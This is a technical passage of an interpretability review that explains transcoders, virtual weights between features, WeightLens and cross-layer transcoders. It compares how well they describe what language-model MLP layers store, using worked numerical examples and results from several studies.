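$$\underbrace{z_i}_{\text{input-dependent}} \; \underbrace{(\text{dec}_i \cdot \text{enc}_j)}_{\text{input-invariant}}$$

The dot product is the virtual weight between the two features. It is the same for every input because all the earlier layer's nonlinearity is inside $z_i$.

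The same derivation works for a plain MLP. Its output is also a sum of fixed vectors multiplied by activations, so two neurons have a virtual weight too, and the first step is exact for neurons rather than approximate. The advantage of a transcoder is that its features are easier to interpret than neurons and few are active at once. On a given input most of the $z_i$ are zero, so a few earlier features account for what the layer contributes to feature $j$.

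### What the weight predicts

Suppose the earlier feature has the decoder vector $(0.6,\, 0.8,\, 0)$ and the later one has the encoder vector $(1,\, 0.5,\, 0)$. The virtual weight is

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 0 = 1.0$$

so each unit of activation in the earlier feature adds one unit to the later feature's input. Let the later feature have a bias of −2, which means that its input has to exceed 2 before it activates. If the earlier feature has an activation of 3 and nothing else contributes, the later feature activates at $3 - 2 = 1$. If the earlier feature has an activation of 1.5, the later one stays at zero.

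Other features can reverse both results. If they add 1 to the later feature's input, an activation of 1.5 in the earlier feature is enough to activate it, and if they subtract 1.5, an activation of 3 is not. The weight gives the change in the later feature's input per unit of the earlier feature's activation, but whether the later feature activates also depends on its other inputs.

The size of a weight also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling a feature's encoder vector and bias while halving its decoder vector leaves the output of a ReLU transcoder unchanged, but it doubles every weight into the feature and halves every weight out of it. A ranking by weight alone can therefore put a feature with a long decoder vector and tiny activations at the top, even without interference.

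### Connections to tokens and across positions

The same product connects features to anything else that reads from or writes to the residual stream. In the table, $e_t$ and $u_t$ are again the embedding and unembedding vectors of token $t$, and $W_{OV}$ is an attention head's output-value matrix, which determines what the head copies from one token position to another.

| Connection | Fixed factor | Factor that depends on the input |
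|---|---|---|
| Input token to feature $j$ | $e_t \cdot \text{enc}_j$ | whether the token is present |
| Feature $i$ to feature $j$, same position | $\text{dec}_i \cdot \text{enc}_j$ | $z_i$ |
| Feature $i$ to feature $j$, through a head | $\text{enc}_j^\top W_{OV}\, \text{dec}_i$ | $z_i$ × attention |
| Feature $i$ to output token | $u_t \cdot \text{dec}_i$ | $z_i$ |

The input-token products, which Dunefsky and colleagues call de-embeddings, rank every vocabulary token by how much it directly activates a feature. For one feature in GPT-2 small's first layer, the highest-ranked tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames. The output-token products are the same vocabulary projection that Geva and colleagues applied to neurons.

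For the attention row, suppose a head's $W_{OV}$ swaps the first and third coordinates. It turns the decoder vector $(0.6,\, 0.8,\, 0)$ into $(0,\, 0.8,\, 0.6)$, whose dot product with $(1,\, 0.5,\, 0)$ is 0.4. If the feature's activation is 3 at an earlier word and the head gives that word half its attention, the later feature receives $3 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.6$. The 0.4 comes from the weights, while the activation and the attention come from running the model.

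To trace a behaviour on a particular prompt, Dunefsky and colleagues start from one feature, compute all the contributions to it, keep the largest few, and repeat this for each of those. The result is a graph of features and attention heads that leads back to the input tokens.

### What the factorisation leaves out

The scale factor in normalisation depends on the input, so Dunefsky and colleagues measure it on each prompt and treat it as a constant. It scales every contribution to a feature at a given position equally, so it doesn't change their order, but it can determine whether the feature activates. If normalisation shrinks the stream by 40% in the example above, an activation of 3 adds only 1.8, and the later feature stays off.

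Attention is a larger gap because the fixed factor for a head describes what the head copies, not when it attends to a word. Features can also change where a head attends, but the method ignores that effect because it takes the attention pattern from the prompt as given. These simplifications are common. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also hold normalisation and attention patterns fixed when they trace connections between neurons.

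A virtual weight also covers only the direct path between two features. The earlier feature may affect the later one through a feature $m$ in a layer between them. This path has strength $(\text{dec}_i \cdot \text{enc}_m)(\text{dec}_m \cdot \text{enc}_j)$, but only on inputs where $m$ is active. In GPT-2 small, each intermediate layer has 24,576 such paths for every pair of features, so two features with a direct weight of zero can still be strongly connected.

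An MLP can affect the output more through later MLPs than directly. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Performance on the task fell by 14% when they disrupted only the direct path from MLP 8 to the output, and by 39% when they disrupted only its paths through later MLPs. For MLP 10, the direct path mattered more, with performance falling by 56% when they disrupted that path and by 16% when they disrupted the indirect one.

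### How transcoders compared with autoencoders

Everything so far depends on the transcoder copying the layer accurately and having understandable features. Dunefsky and colleagues tested both on GPT-2 small (120 million parameters) and two Pythia models (410 million and 1.4 billion). For each model, they trained several transcoders and autoencoders with different sparsity penalties. They then replaced the MLP's output with the output of each one and measured how well the model still predicted 3.2 million tokens of web text.

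With the same number of active features, the transcoders performed as well as or better than the autoencoders in all three models, and their lead seemed to grow with model size. The comparison favoured the transcoders somewhat, because Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used the same one for the autoencoders.

To compare interpretability, a person examined 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an autoencoder, both for layer 15 of Pythia-410M. The features were shuffled, and the rater saw the passages that activated each one most without knowing which tool it came from. The rater found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features, a difference that could easily be chance. But 16 of the 38 autoencoder features responded to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the 41 transcoder features.

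A larger comparison found a clearer advantage for transcoders in interpretability but a less favourable result on prediction loss. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, had a language model describe about 500 features from each tool and then use each description to pick out the passages that activated the feature. For Pythia-160M, with 32 active features, the language model was right 78.7% of the time for transcoder features and 70.2% for autoencoder features, where guessing would give 50%. However, the transcoder raised Pythia's prediction loss by 1.23% and the autoencoder by 1.10%, and with 64 active features the gap was wider, at 1.46% against 0.79%. Adding a linear shortcut to the transcoder, which makes it a skip transcoder, reversed the result on loss.

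Whether transcoders lose accuracy depends on the training setup. Their main advantage for reading associations is that they describe how the MLP maps inputs to outputs.

### The greater-than circuit

The year-completion task allowed transcoders to be checked against an earlier analysis based on neurons. Hanna and colleagues had found that attention heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence, where MLPs 8 to 11 raise the probability of later years. No neuron in MLP 10 could do this alone, because a neuron's output vector always favours the same years, while the right answer depends on the start year. Together, the ten most important neurons roughly computed "greater than".

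A transcoder feature also has only one output vector, so the transcoder needs several features. Dunefsky and colleagues ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and selected the MLP 10 features whose activations varied most. They then used weights to find what input those features respond to. One attention head in layer 9 was known to carry the year, so they multiplied through its output-value matrix to find which first-layer features connected most strongly to each selected feature. The tokens that most activated those first-layer features included two-digit numbers. Only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence.

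On the output side, the three features that varied most each raised the scores of some years and lowered those of others. Each responded most strongly to start years near the point where its output switched from lowering to raising. Each feature's association is roughly "a start year in this range leads to the years after it", and a handful with different ranges together approximate "greater than". Dunefsky and colleagues read the connections from weights, but they needed the prompts to select the features and prior work to select the head.

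To compare transcoder features with neurons, they kept only the $k$ features or neurons with the most variable activations, set the rest of the layer to zero and measured performance for every $k$ up to 100. The transcoder did better when $k$ was below 24. A few features recovered most of the original performance, while neurons needed a much larger $k$ to match it.

Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply. Dunefsky and colleagues suggest this happened because the feature raises all years about equally, but an exactly equal increase would cancel out of their measure, which only compares years with one another. The feature may instead act through the final normalisation or MLP 11. They also plotted the results without this feature, which makes the transcoder look better, but they only knew to remove it after seeing the drop. Even the full transcoder did not match the original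 MLP.

Ranking units by how much their activations vary may also have disadvantaged the neurons, since a neuron's activation can vary a lot without affecting the answer. Arora and colleagues instead ranked neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated effect on the output, and about 200 were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement. These neuron circuits were about as small as those built from autoencoder features, though the study didn't test transcoders.

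*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares transcoders with neurons, mainly in Gemma 3 4B. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons at each token and trained one linear map to correct the layer's output. The resulting model matched the original's predictions more closely than a model with transcoders did, although the transcoders reproduced the MLP's output more accurately. Transcoders were much better at isolating narrow patterns. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it, then checked the passage that activated each one most. The feature was responding to the phrase in 75.6% of cases and the neuron in almost none. The researchers are unsure, though, how far the original model represents such patterns as separate units.

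### Identifying features without seeing the text

The greater-than study began with a known behaviour. To test whether transcoders also help when nobody knows the answer in advance, Dunefsky and colleagues picked nine features from the ninth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers and tried to work out what activated them. They could use any information from the weights, run the model on prompts and see which features were active at which positions, but they could not read the prompts until they had committed to a guess.

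For one feature, they chose a prompt that strongly activated it and traced the contributions back. At the same position, the main contributors were first-layer features whose de-embeddings were all variants of a semicolon. A feature for years such as 1973 and 1967 contributed from one position earlier, and a feature for an opening bracket contributed from a few positions before that. Between the bracket and the year was a seventh-layer feature with no clear tokens of its own, but its strongest virtual weights came from first-layer features for Eastern European and English surnames. They guessed that the original feature responded to semicolons in academic citations, and the passages that activated it most did have the form "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

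They counted five of the nine guesses as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures. In one of the successes, they correctly predicted that a feature had no clear meaning. In one failure, they guessed that a feature responded to "biology" as a field of study, but it responded to scientific subjects in general. In the other, they guessed phrases like "with a total estimated", but the feature depended more broadly on the surrounding context.

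First-layer features often respond to a single token, so a list of the active ones can reveal much of the hidden text. In seven of the nine cases, Dunefsky and colleagues therefore did not let themselves see which first-layer features were active. These seven include both failures, one partial success and four successes. The sample is too small to estimate a success rate, and the people who developed the method also judged the guesses.

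Some errors came from the transcoders themselves. One feature responded to "caught", with an activation of 20.0 on "He was caught" and only 0.8 on "He caught the ball". When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced all the earlier MLPs with transcoders, the activations were 16.5 and 9.0. The replacement removed most of the difference between the two uses, so reading those transcoders' weights could not have fully explained it. The citation feature kept its meaning under the same replacement, but its activation on a sample citation fell from 12.5 to 4.9.

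Prompts mattered even in the successful cases. The citation feature has a virtual weight from every feature in every earlier layer, and the activations showed which of these to examine. They also showed the year's route to the feature, which went through an attention head in layer 5 on one prompt and a head in layer 2 on another. The weights then showed what each contributor represented. WeightLens, a later method, is meant to describe features without prompts.

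## How many transcoder features can be described from weights alone?

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) applied WeightLens, a method that uses weights alone to describe each feature by a list of tokens, to existing transcoders for three models. WeightLens produced a description that passed the paper's check for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small (about 173,000 of 295,000), 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B (about 139,000 of 426,000) and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B.

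### How WeightLens builds a description

WeightLens starts at the model's first layer, which the paper numbers 0, and works upwards. For each feature, it multiplies the encoder vector by the embedding of every token, which gives the de-embedding scores that Dunefsky and colleagues read by hand. It then converts each token's score into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the score differs from the average:

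$$z_t = \frac{e_t \cdot \text{enc}_j - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Only tokens with unusually high z-scores become candidates. The cut-off has to be strict because the vocabulary is large. If the scores of Gemma's 256,000 tokens followed a bell curve, about eight would exceed a z-score of 4 by chance, and usually none would exceed 5.

Earlier features are the second source of candidates. WeightLens computes the virtual weight from every feature in every earlier layer, again keeps only the outliers, and adds those features' token lists to the candidates. It then runs the model on each candidate token by itself and discards the tokens that don't activate the feature. To describe the feature's output, it multiplies the decoder vector by the unembedding matrix and keeps the tokens that the feature promotes unusually strongly. Finally, a standard language-processing tool merges different forms of the same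 word.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues state that this procedure assumes a connection is meaningful only if it is much stronger than the others. It also assumes that if the weights strongly support a token, and the token fits the feature's concept, the feature should activate on it regardless of context.

Feature 8684 in layer 20 of Gemma shows why the method needs earlier features. It responds to the word "all", but the tokens with the highest de-embedding scores are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. It has a very strong virtual weight from a layer 18 feature whose own top tokens are "All", "all" and "ALL", so WeightLens can get the right description from that feature even though direct projection fails. When the researchers traced the prompt "The team completed all", the same connection was one of the two largest contributions to the layer 20 feature.

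### What the check adds

The check uses the model's activations, so WeightLens is not purely weight-based. But the check needs no text dataset, because its only inputs are the tokens that the weights suggested. In principle, WeightLens could find a rare word that activates a feature even if no dataset contained that word, provided the transcoder had learned a feature for it.

Without the check, the descriptions would be much worse. One feature in layer 21 responds to insects that live on plants, especially larvae, but one of its strongest connections comes from a feature for questions and FAQ pages. Running the model on the candidate tokens filters out such connections. It also prevents errors from accumulating, since descriptions of features in later layers can include earlier ones.

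The second assumption is about all contexts, however, and the check only tests a token in isolation. It can also reject a connection that matters. For example, a feature in layer 3 responds to Python code that uses the plotting library matplotlib. A feature for "plots" and "plotted" connects strongly to it, but neither word activates the layer 3 feature in isolation. The word "receptor" does, and that word also appears often in the passages that activate the feature most. WeightLens therefore keeps "receptor" and misses the plotting code, so its description is correct but incomplete.

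WeightLens is meant for features that work regardless of context. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes it too broadly, as a method that infers what features mean from weights, regardless of context.

### Which layers have readable features

In Gemma and Llama, the share of features with a validated description is highest in the early layers, where many features reliably respond to particular tokens. It falls in the middle layers and partly recovers towards the end. GPT-2 small has no such dip. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from rotary position embeddings, a way of encoding word order inside attention that Gemma and Llama use and GPT-2 doesn't. They didn't test this, and the models' differences in size, training data and type of MLP could also explain it.

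Describing features from weights alone works worst at Gemma's layer 12, where few features have a validated description. Most respond to very specific, context-dependent patterns. For example, feature 619 activates on things that the text has already mentioned or that a word such as "this", "former" or "latter" refers to. A list of tokens can't describe this feature, because almost any noun can refer back to something.

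The low share in layer 12 may be partly due to the transcoder's sparsity. Only about six of its features are active at each token, compared with 70 to 88 in layers 0 to 7 and 13 to 41 in layers 18 to 25. Limiting a transcoder to so few active features encourages it to learn specific combinations, and a less sparse one might have more features for single words. Golimblevskaia and colleagues did not compare transcoders of different sparsity for the same layer.

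Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, found a similar pattern in the same model with a different tool and no forward passes. They projected each sparse autoencoder feature's decoder vector onto the vocabulary and looked at the top ten tokens. A feature passed if these tokens had similar spellings and embeddings and the feature's effect was concentrated on a few tokens. On average, 24.0% of features passed in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B, with more in the early and late layers than in the middle.

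Liu and Deng set each of their three cut-offs at the median of one chosen layer, so between 0% and 50% of that layer's features could pass all three, depending on how much the criteria overlapped. Their percentages therefore don't confirm WeightLens's 32.7%. The U-shape is better evidence because it barely changed when they moved the cut-offs anywhere between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, many early features had coherent input tokens and almost none had coherent output tokens. After the first third of the model, almost no features had coherent input tokens, and by the last layer more than half had coherent output tokens. A method that projects only the input side or only the output side of each feature would therefore miss most of the readable features in part of the model.

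### Reading "apologize" → "for"

Golimblevskaia and colleagues found their clearest associations in layer 21 of Gemma, near the end of the model. Features there often link a word to one that usually follows it. One responds to "apologize" and promotes "for", and another links "will" to "be". In these cases, the input tokens can be read from the encoder vector or from earlier features, and the output token can be read from the decoder vector.

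The evidence is weaker for the output tokens, though, because WeightLens checks only the input tokens. It doesn't test whether the feature raises the probability of the tokens on its output list. Liu and Deng tested this for autoencoder features. They took features with coherent output tokens, ran the model on the prompt that activated each one most, and removed the feature. The score of its top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model. Removing another feature of matched size that was active at the same position, but had no coherent tokens, changed the score by only 0.02 to 0.13. Output lists read from weights can therefore predict a feature's effects, at least where the list is coherent and the feature is strongly active.

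Other features are only partly readable this way. Feature 91 in layer 21 activates on "on" and certain verbs, and it mainly produces phrases such as "the basis of". Projecting its decoder vector gives the tokens that the feature promotes immediately, but not the later words of a phrase. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found the full phrases by letting the model generate up to 15 more tokens and tracing which of them the feature had influenced.

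### How the descriptions compare

They also compared WeightLens with two methods in which a language model describes a feature after seeing the passages that activate it most. One set of descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, and the other from a method called MaxAct*, which drew its passages from 2.3 billion tokens of text. The tests used about 250 features per layer of Gemma and four measures:

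- **Clarity:** a language model writes text that fits the description, and the score is high if this text activates the feature more than ordinary text does.
- **Responsiveness:** a language model judges which ordinary passages fit the description, and the score is high if those passages activate the feature more than others.
- **Purity:** this uses the same passages but also penalises a description if the feature activates on unrelated ones.
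- **Faithfulness:** the researchers turn the feature up, down or off and see whether the described concept becomes more or less common in what the model writes.

All four run from 0 to 1. Averaged over the ten layers tested, the results were:

| | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeightLens | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| MaxAct* | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
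| Neuronpedia | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.04 |

WeightLens had the highest clarity in every layer, partly because its descriptions consist of tokens that have already activated the feature, and a language model asked to write matching text will probably use those tokens. It did slightly worse than MaxAct* on responsiveness in layers 0 to 10 and better from layer 12 on.

It scored lower than MaxAct* on purity in all ten layers, with the largest gap in layer 10 (0.29 versus 0.55). The matplotlib feature shows how this happens. A description that mentions only "receptor" can be clear and still leave out much of what activates the feature. For anyone who wants a complete list of associations, purity is the most important of the four measures.

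Every method scored too low on faithfulness for the metric to distinguish them. Golimblevskaia and colleagues think changing one transcoder feature rarely has much effect because the model can produce the same output in other ways. They suggest testing groups of features instead.

Adding output tokens to the descriptions lowered clarity in every layer, which makes sense because clarity measures what activates a feature. Having a language model rewrite the lists made no consistent difference.

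The scores probably cover only features that WeightLens could describe. Neuronpedia's clarity score in layer 12 was 0.28 in this comparison but 0.14 elsewhere in the same study, which suggests that this comparison used easier features. Features without a validated description are harder for other methods too, and their Neuronpedia descriptions also scored poorly.

### What the remaining features have in common

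Most features that WeightLens can't describe seem to depend on context, which reaches them through attention. The product of a decoder vector and an encoder vector doesn't include where the heads attend, so it can't show that a feature depends on, say, an opening bracket a few words earlier.

The citation feature that Dunefsky and colleagues identified in GPT-2 small would probably fail WeightLens's check because a semicolon alone provides no name, year or bracket. In their hand count of Pythia-410M features, few responded to a single token regardless of context, which also suggests that context-dependent features are common in middle layers.

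Golimblevskaia and colleagues built a second method, CircuitLens, for these features. It runs the model on text, finds the earlier words that contributed through attention, hides the rest and groups the passages by the features and heads involved. They found the pattern behind feature 619 this way. Unlike the first method, CircuitLens depends on input text, and layer 12 was still difficult. With passages from the larger dataset, CircuitLens's clarity was 0.27 in that layer, compared with about 0.8 in layers 0, 4 and 15.

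Part of what attention does can still be read from weights. Liu and Deng multiplied pairs of feature decoder vectors through the query and key matrices of the next layer's heads, which determine where each head attends:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q^\top\, \text{dec}_i) \cdot (W_K^\top\, \text{dec}_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Leaving normalisation aside, this fixed number measures how much feature $i$ at one position draws the head's attention towards feature $j$ at another. In Gemma, these scores were highest in the middle layers, where the fewest features had coherent tokens. The scores also predicted behaviour. The head's attention changed far more after the removal of a feature identified from the weights as directing attention narrowly than after the removal of a matched feature, with a median ratio of at least 43 in each test.

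These scores aren't enough to describe a context-dependent feature. Many features are active at each position in real text, and all of them affect where the head attends, so the score for one pair doesn't determine it. Liu and Deng used the scores to find features that steer attention, not to work out which context a given feature depends on.

Some features that seem to depend on context may respond mainly to particular words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tested autoencoder features that seemed to respond to reasoning by inserting a few of each feature's associated tokens into other text. This alone significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset, though the effect was weak for some. Such features could still fail a test with one word in isolation. Trying short combinations of tokens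 might therefore raise WeightLens's coverage, but the number of combinations grows very quickly with length.

*Weight Oracles* (2026) instead trains a language model to read another network's weights directly. The language model had to calculate the output of a small transformer's MLP block from the block's weights and input in a single pass, but its performance stalled at 45%. It had learned to copy the input, which the block adds to its output, and to ignore the weight matrices. The paper attributes the failure to the difficulty of chaining several operations in one pass.

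### Describing features and recovering associations

The 32.7% figure is the share of transcoder features that were described, not the share of Gemma's stored associations that researchers can recover. It counts a feature that is active once in a million tokens the same as one that is active in every sentence, so the described features could account for much more or much less than a third of what the MLP layers write. The transcoders also only approximate those layers, and no description of their features can cover what they fail to reproduce.

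WeightLens also favours associations that a single token can trigger, such as "apologize" to "for". Many facts are about people and places whose names take several tokens, so the MLP can respond correctly only after attention has combined those tokens. A feature that links the Eiffel Tower to Paris should not activate on "Tower" alone, and if it doesn't, WeightLens will reject that token. The associations it reads most easily are therefore mostly about which words go together. It will probably fail to describe many of the features that store the facts people most want to find.

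## What do skip and cross-layer transcoders change?

A plain transcoder rebuilds each MLP's output from a few features that read from and write to only that layer. A skip transcoder lets part of the output bypass the features, and a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets a feature write to the outputs of later MLPs as well as its own. Researchers built both variants to copy the model more accurately with few active features, but each also changes what a list of features describes.

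### A linear map alongside the features

Paulo and colleagues introduced the skip transcoder, which adds one matrix to the usual formula:

$$f(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ and the bias form an affine map (a linear map plus a constant). This map is active on every input and doesn't count towards the limit of $K$ features.

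With 32 active features, a plain transcoder can respond to at most 32 directions in its input at a time, while an MLP usually has far more active neurons and responds to far more directions. Suppose one thing a layer does is shrink everything in the stream slightly. The stream in Pythia-160M has 768 dimensions, so copying this exactly would take 1,536 ReLU features, one for positive values and one for negative values in each dimension, and about half of them would be active on any input. A skip matrix can do the same thing without using any features.

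Even a nonlinear neuron's output is partly linear in its input. If the input to a ReLU neuron follows a bell curve centred on zero, the best-fitting straight line accounts for 73% of the variance in the neuron's output. For a neuron that is active on only a tenth of inputs, the figure is still 27%. A skip matrix can capture these linear parts for all of a layer's neurons at once, which leaves less for the features to reproduce.

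Paulo and colleagues trained transcoders both with and without a skip on only one model, Pythia-160M. With 32 active features, the skip cut the plain transcoder's increase in prediction loss by about 40%, to 0.73%, and with 64 it cut the increase by about 60%, to 0.59%. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), a common measure of reconstruction error, fell in all six layers they measured, with the largest drop in layer 4, from 25.7% to 12.6%. The features were no harder to interpret with the skip. A language model matched descriptions of them to passages with 80.9% accuracy, about two points higher than without the skip.

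For the larger models, they compared skip transcoders only with sparse autoencoders. All the models in this table had 32 active features:

| | Loss increase, autoencoder | Loss increase, skip transcoder | Accuracy of descriptions, autoencoder | Accuracy of descriptions, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.10% | 0.73% | 70.2% | 80.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.49% | 0.43% | 72.7% | 83.8% |
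| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.50% | 1.00% | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.60% | 0.53% | 75.8% | 79.6% |

The skip transcoders did better in every comparison, but the last three models had no plain transcoders to compare against, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from the skip. The accuracy figures also cover only the features, because the test is to predict when a feature is active, and the skip is always active. Some of what is hard to describe about a layer may therefore have moved into the skip, where it can't lower the score.

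### What goes missing from the feature list

The skip matrix is fixed after training, so, like a feature's encoder and decoder vectors, it does not depend on the input. One could multiply it by the embedding of one token and the unembedding of another to find how strongly the first promotes the second through the skip. But the matrix is dense, so every pair of tokens gets a number, which makes 2.5 billion numbers for a vocabulary of 50,000, and there are no activations to identify the few that matter on a given input.

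The skip could store many associations that would not appear in a list of features. According to the capacity result of Barnfield and colleagues, a 768-by-768 matrix can store up to about 29,000 random key-value pairs.

Adding a skip also makes the feature list itself less certain. For any key $k$ and value $v$,

$$\text{ReLU}(k \cdot x)\,v = (k \cdot x)\,v + \text{ReLU}(-k \cdot x)\,v$$

The left side is a single feature that reads $k$ and writes $v$. On the right, the skip writes $v$ in proportion to $k \cdot x$, and a feature that reads $-k$ cancels it when $k \cdot x$ is negative. If $k \cdot x$ is 3, both sides write $3v$. If it is −2, both write nothing, since the feature on the right adds $2v$ to the skip's $-2v$. Two skip transcoders could therefore behave identically on every input even though only one has a feature that reads $k$ and writes $v$. Training for sparsity should favour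 the left-hand version when $k \cdot x$ is rarely positive, because the other version's feature would be active almost all the time. When $k \cdot x$ is positive about half the time, sparsity gives little reason to prefer either version.

Paulo and colleagues suggested interpreting the skip matrix with a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into terms that each read one direction and write another, but left this for future work. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025), which used a skip transcoder on the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, also postponed the analysis. The directions the decomposition finds are always perpendicular to one another, while features in superposition overlap, so it couldn't recover the three overlapping keys in the earlier two-dimensional example. Paulo and colleagues also proposed comparing the skip with an affine approximation of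 the MLP itself, which would show whether the skip contains anything beyond the layer's average linear behaviour.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of interpretability tools for Google's Gemma 3 models, write that some features are spread over several layers, and that a layer may simply rotate or copy what earlier layers wrote. They expect the skip to handle this rotating and copying, so that the decoder can represent what is new or nonlinear. If they are right, the skip mostly removes copying from the feature list, not facts. They give this as a motivation and don't test it in the paper.

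For reading connections between layers, the skip has an advantage. Take the earlier pair of features with decoder vector $(0.6,\, 0.8,\, 0)$, encoder vector $(1,\, 0.5,\, 0)$ and a virtual weight of 1.0, and suppose an MLP between them has a skip that writes back −0.4 times whatever it reads. Leaving normalisation aside, the connection becomes

$$\text{enc}_j \cdot (\text{dec}_i + W_{\text{skip}}\,\text{dec}_i) = 1.0 - 0.4 = 0.6$$

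on every input. With a plain transcoder, the same effect would have to pass through features in the middle layer, which are active on some inputs and not on others. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a joint study by researchers at five organisations, point out that skips in this way give each feature effective decoder vectors in later layers, much as a CLT does.

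### One feature, many layers

A CLT learns those later decoder vectors separately for each feature. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues trained CLTs on Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small 18-layer research model. The idea of one feature spanning several layers came from crosscoders, a variant of sparse autoencoders that Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024).

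Let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $\hat y^{\ell}$ the CLT's reconstruction of that layer's MLP output. Then

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Each feature has one encoder vector, which reads at its own layer, and a separate decoder vector for that layer and each later one. In a three-layer model, a feature in layer 1 has three decoder vectors, and features from all three layers add up to the output of the third MLP.

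Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) suit models in which several MLPs write the same concept. In the 18-layer model, as in several others, the residual stream grows longer from layer to layer, and normalisation scales it back down before each layer reads it. If the stream doubles in length and no layer amplifies a concept, the next layer reads that concept at half its former strength. Later MLPs therefore often write the concept again. Per-layer transcoders need a separate feature for each repetition, but a CLT can use one feature with several decoder vectors.

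The sparsity penalty encourages this merging:

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

Here $\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|$ is the norm of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors, and $c$ and $\lambda$ are constants. Since tanh never exceeds 1, an active feature adds at most $\lambda$ to the penalty, however many layers it writes to. Ten separate features that do the same job can add as much as $10\lambda$.

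A CLT can still split one association among many features that respond to different contexts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the CLT grew. A reader would have to assemble a single entry for "say 'during'" from several features.

The extra decoder vectors make a CLT much larger. For a model with 36 layers, a CLT needs 666 decoder matrices, while per-layer transcoders need 36. For the Qwen3-8B-Base model in *Cross-Layer TopK*, with 32,768 features per layer, the CLT's decoders alone contain about 89 billion parameters, roughly eleven times as many as the model itself.

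### Path length, replacement and completeness

Ameisen and colleagues built attribution graphs to compare CLTs with per-layer transcoders. These graphs extend Dunefsky and colleagues' prompt-by-prompt tracing and add error nodes for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. The researchers calculate each connection's strength by taking the absolute value of its contribution, then rescaling so that the strengths of the connections into each node sum to 1. They multiply the strengths along a path to get its influence.

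The average path length is the average number of steps from an input token to the output, weighted by each path's influence. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens through features rather than starting at an error node. The completeness score is the share of incoming connections that come from features or tokens, weighted by the influence of the node each connection enters.

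If errors supply 20% of the input to every node, completeness is 0.8 whatever the graph looks like. The replacement score also depends on the number of steps, since errors enter at each one. It is $0.8^2 = 0.64$ with two steps and $0.8^4 = 0.41$ with four.

For the 18-layer model, with 10 million features of each kind, Ameisen and colleagues reported:

| | Cross-layer transcoder | Per-layer transcoders |
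|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |

They list these figures beside links to example graphs, which use one prompt for path length and another for the two scores. The figures may therefore describe those prompts rather than averages. On a larger set of prompts, they found that switching to CLTs improved the scores more than any other change of method.

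Shorter paths could explain most of the difference in replacement scores. Raising each completeness score to the power of the path length gives $0.80^{2.3} = 0.60$ for the CLT and $0.78^{3.7} = 0.40$ for the per-layer transcoders, close to the reported 0.61 and 0.37. This rough estimate suggests that the CLT explains about as much of each feature's input as the per-layer transcoders do, and scores higher because its paths have fewer steps where errors can enter.

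A high replacement score doesn't make a graph readable. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* notes that a graph made from all of a model's original neurons would score 1.0, since nothing is left unexplained. The score is therefore useful only for comparing graphs with similar numbers of active units. With 10 to 100 active units, one set of transcoders in that paper scored higher than neurons and another did not.

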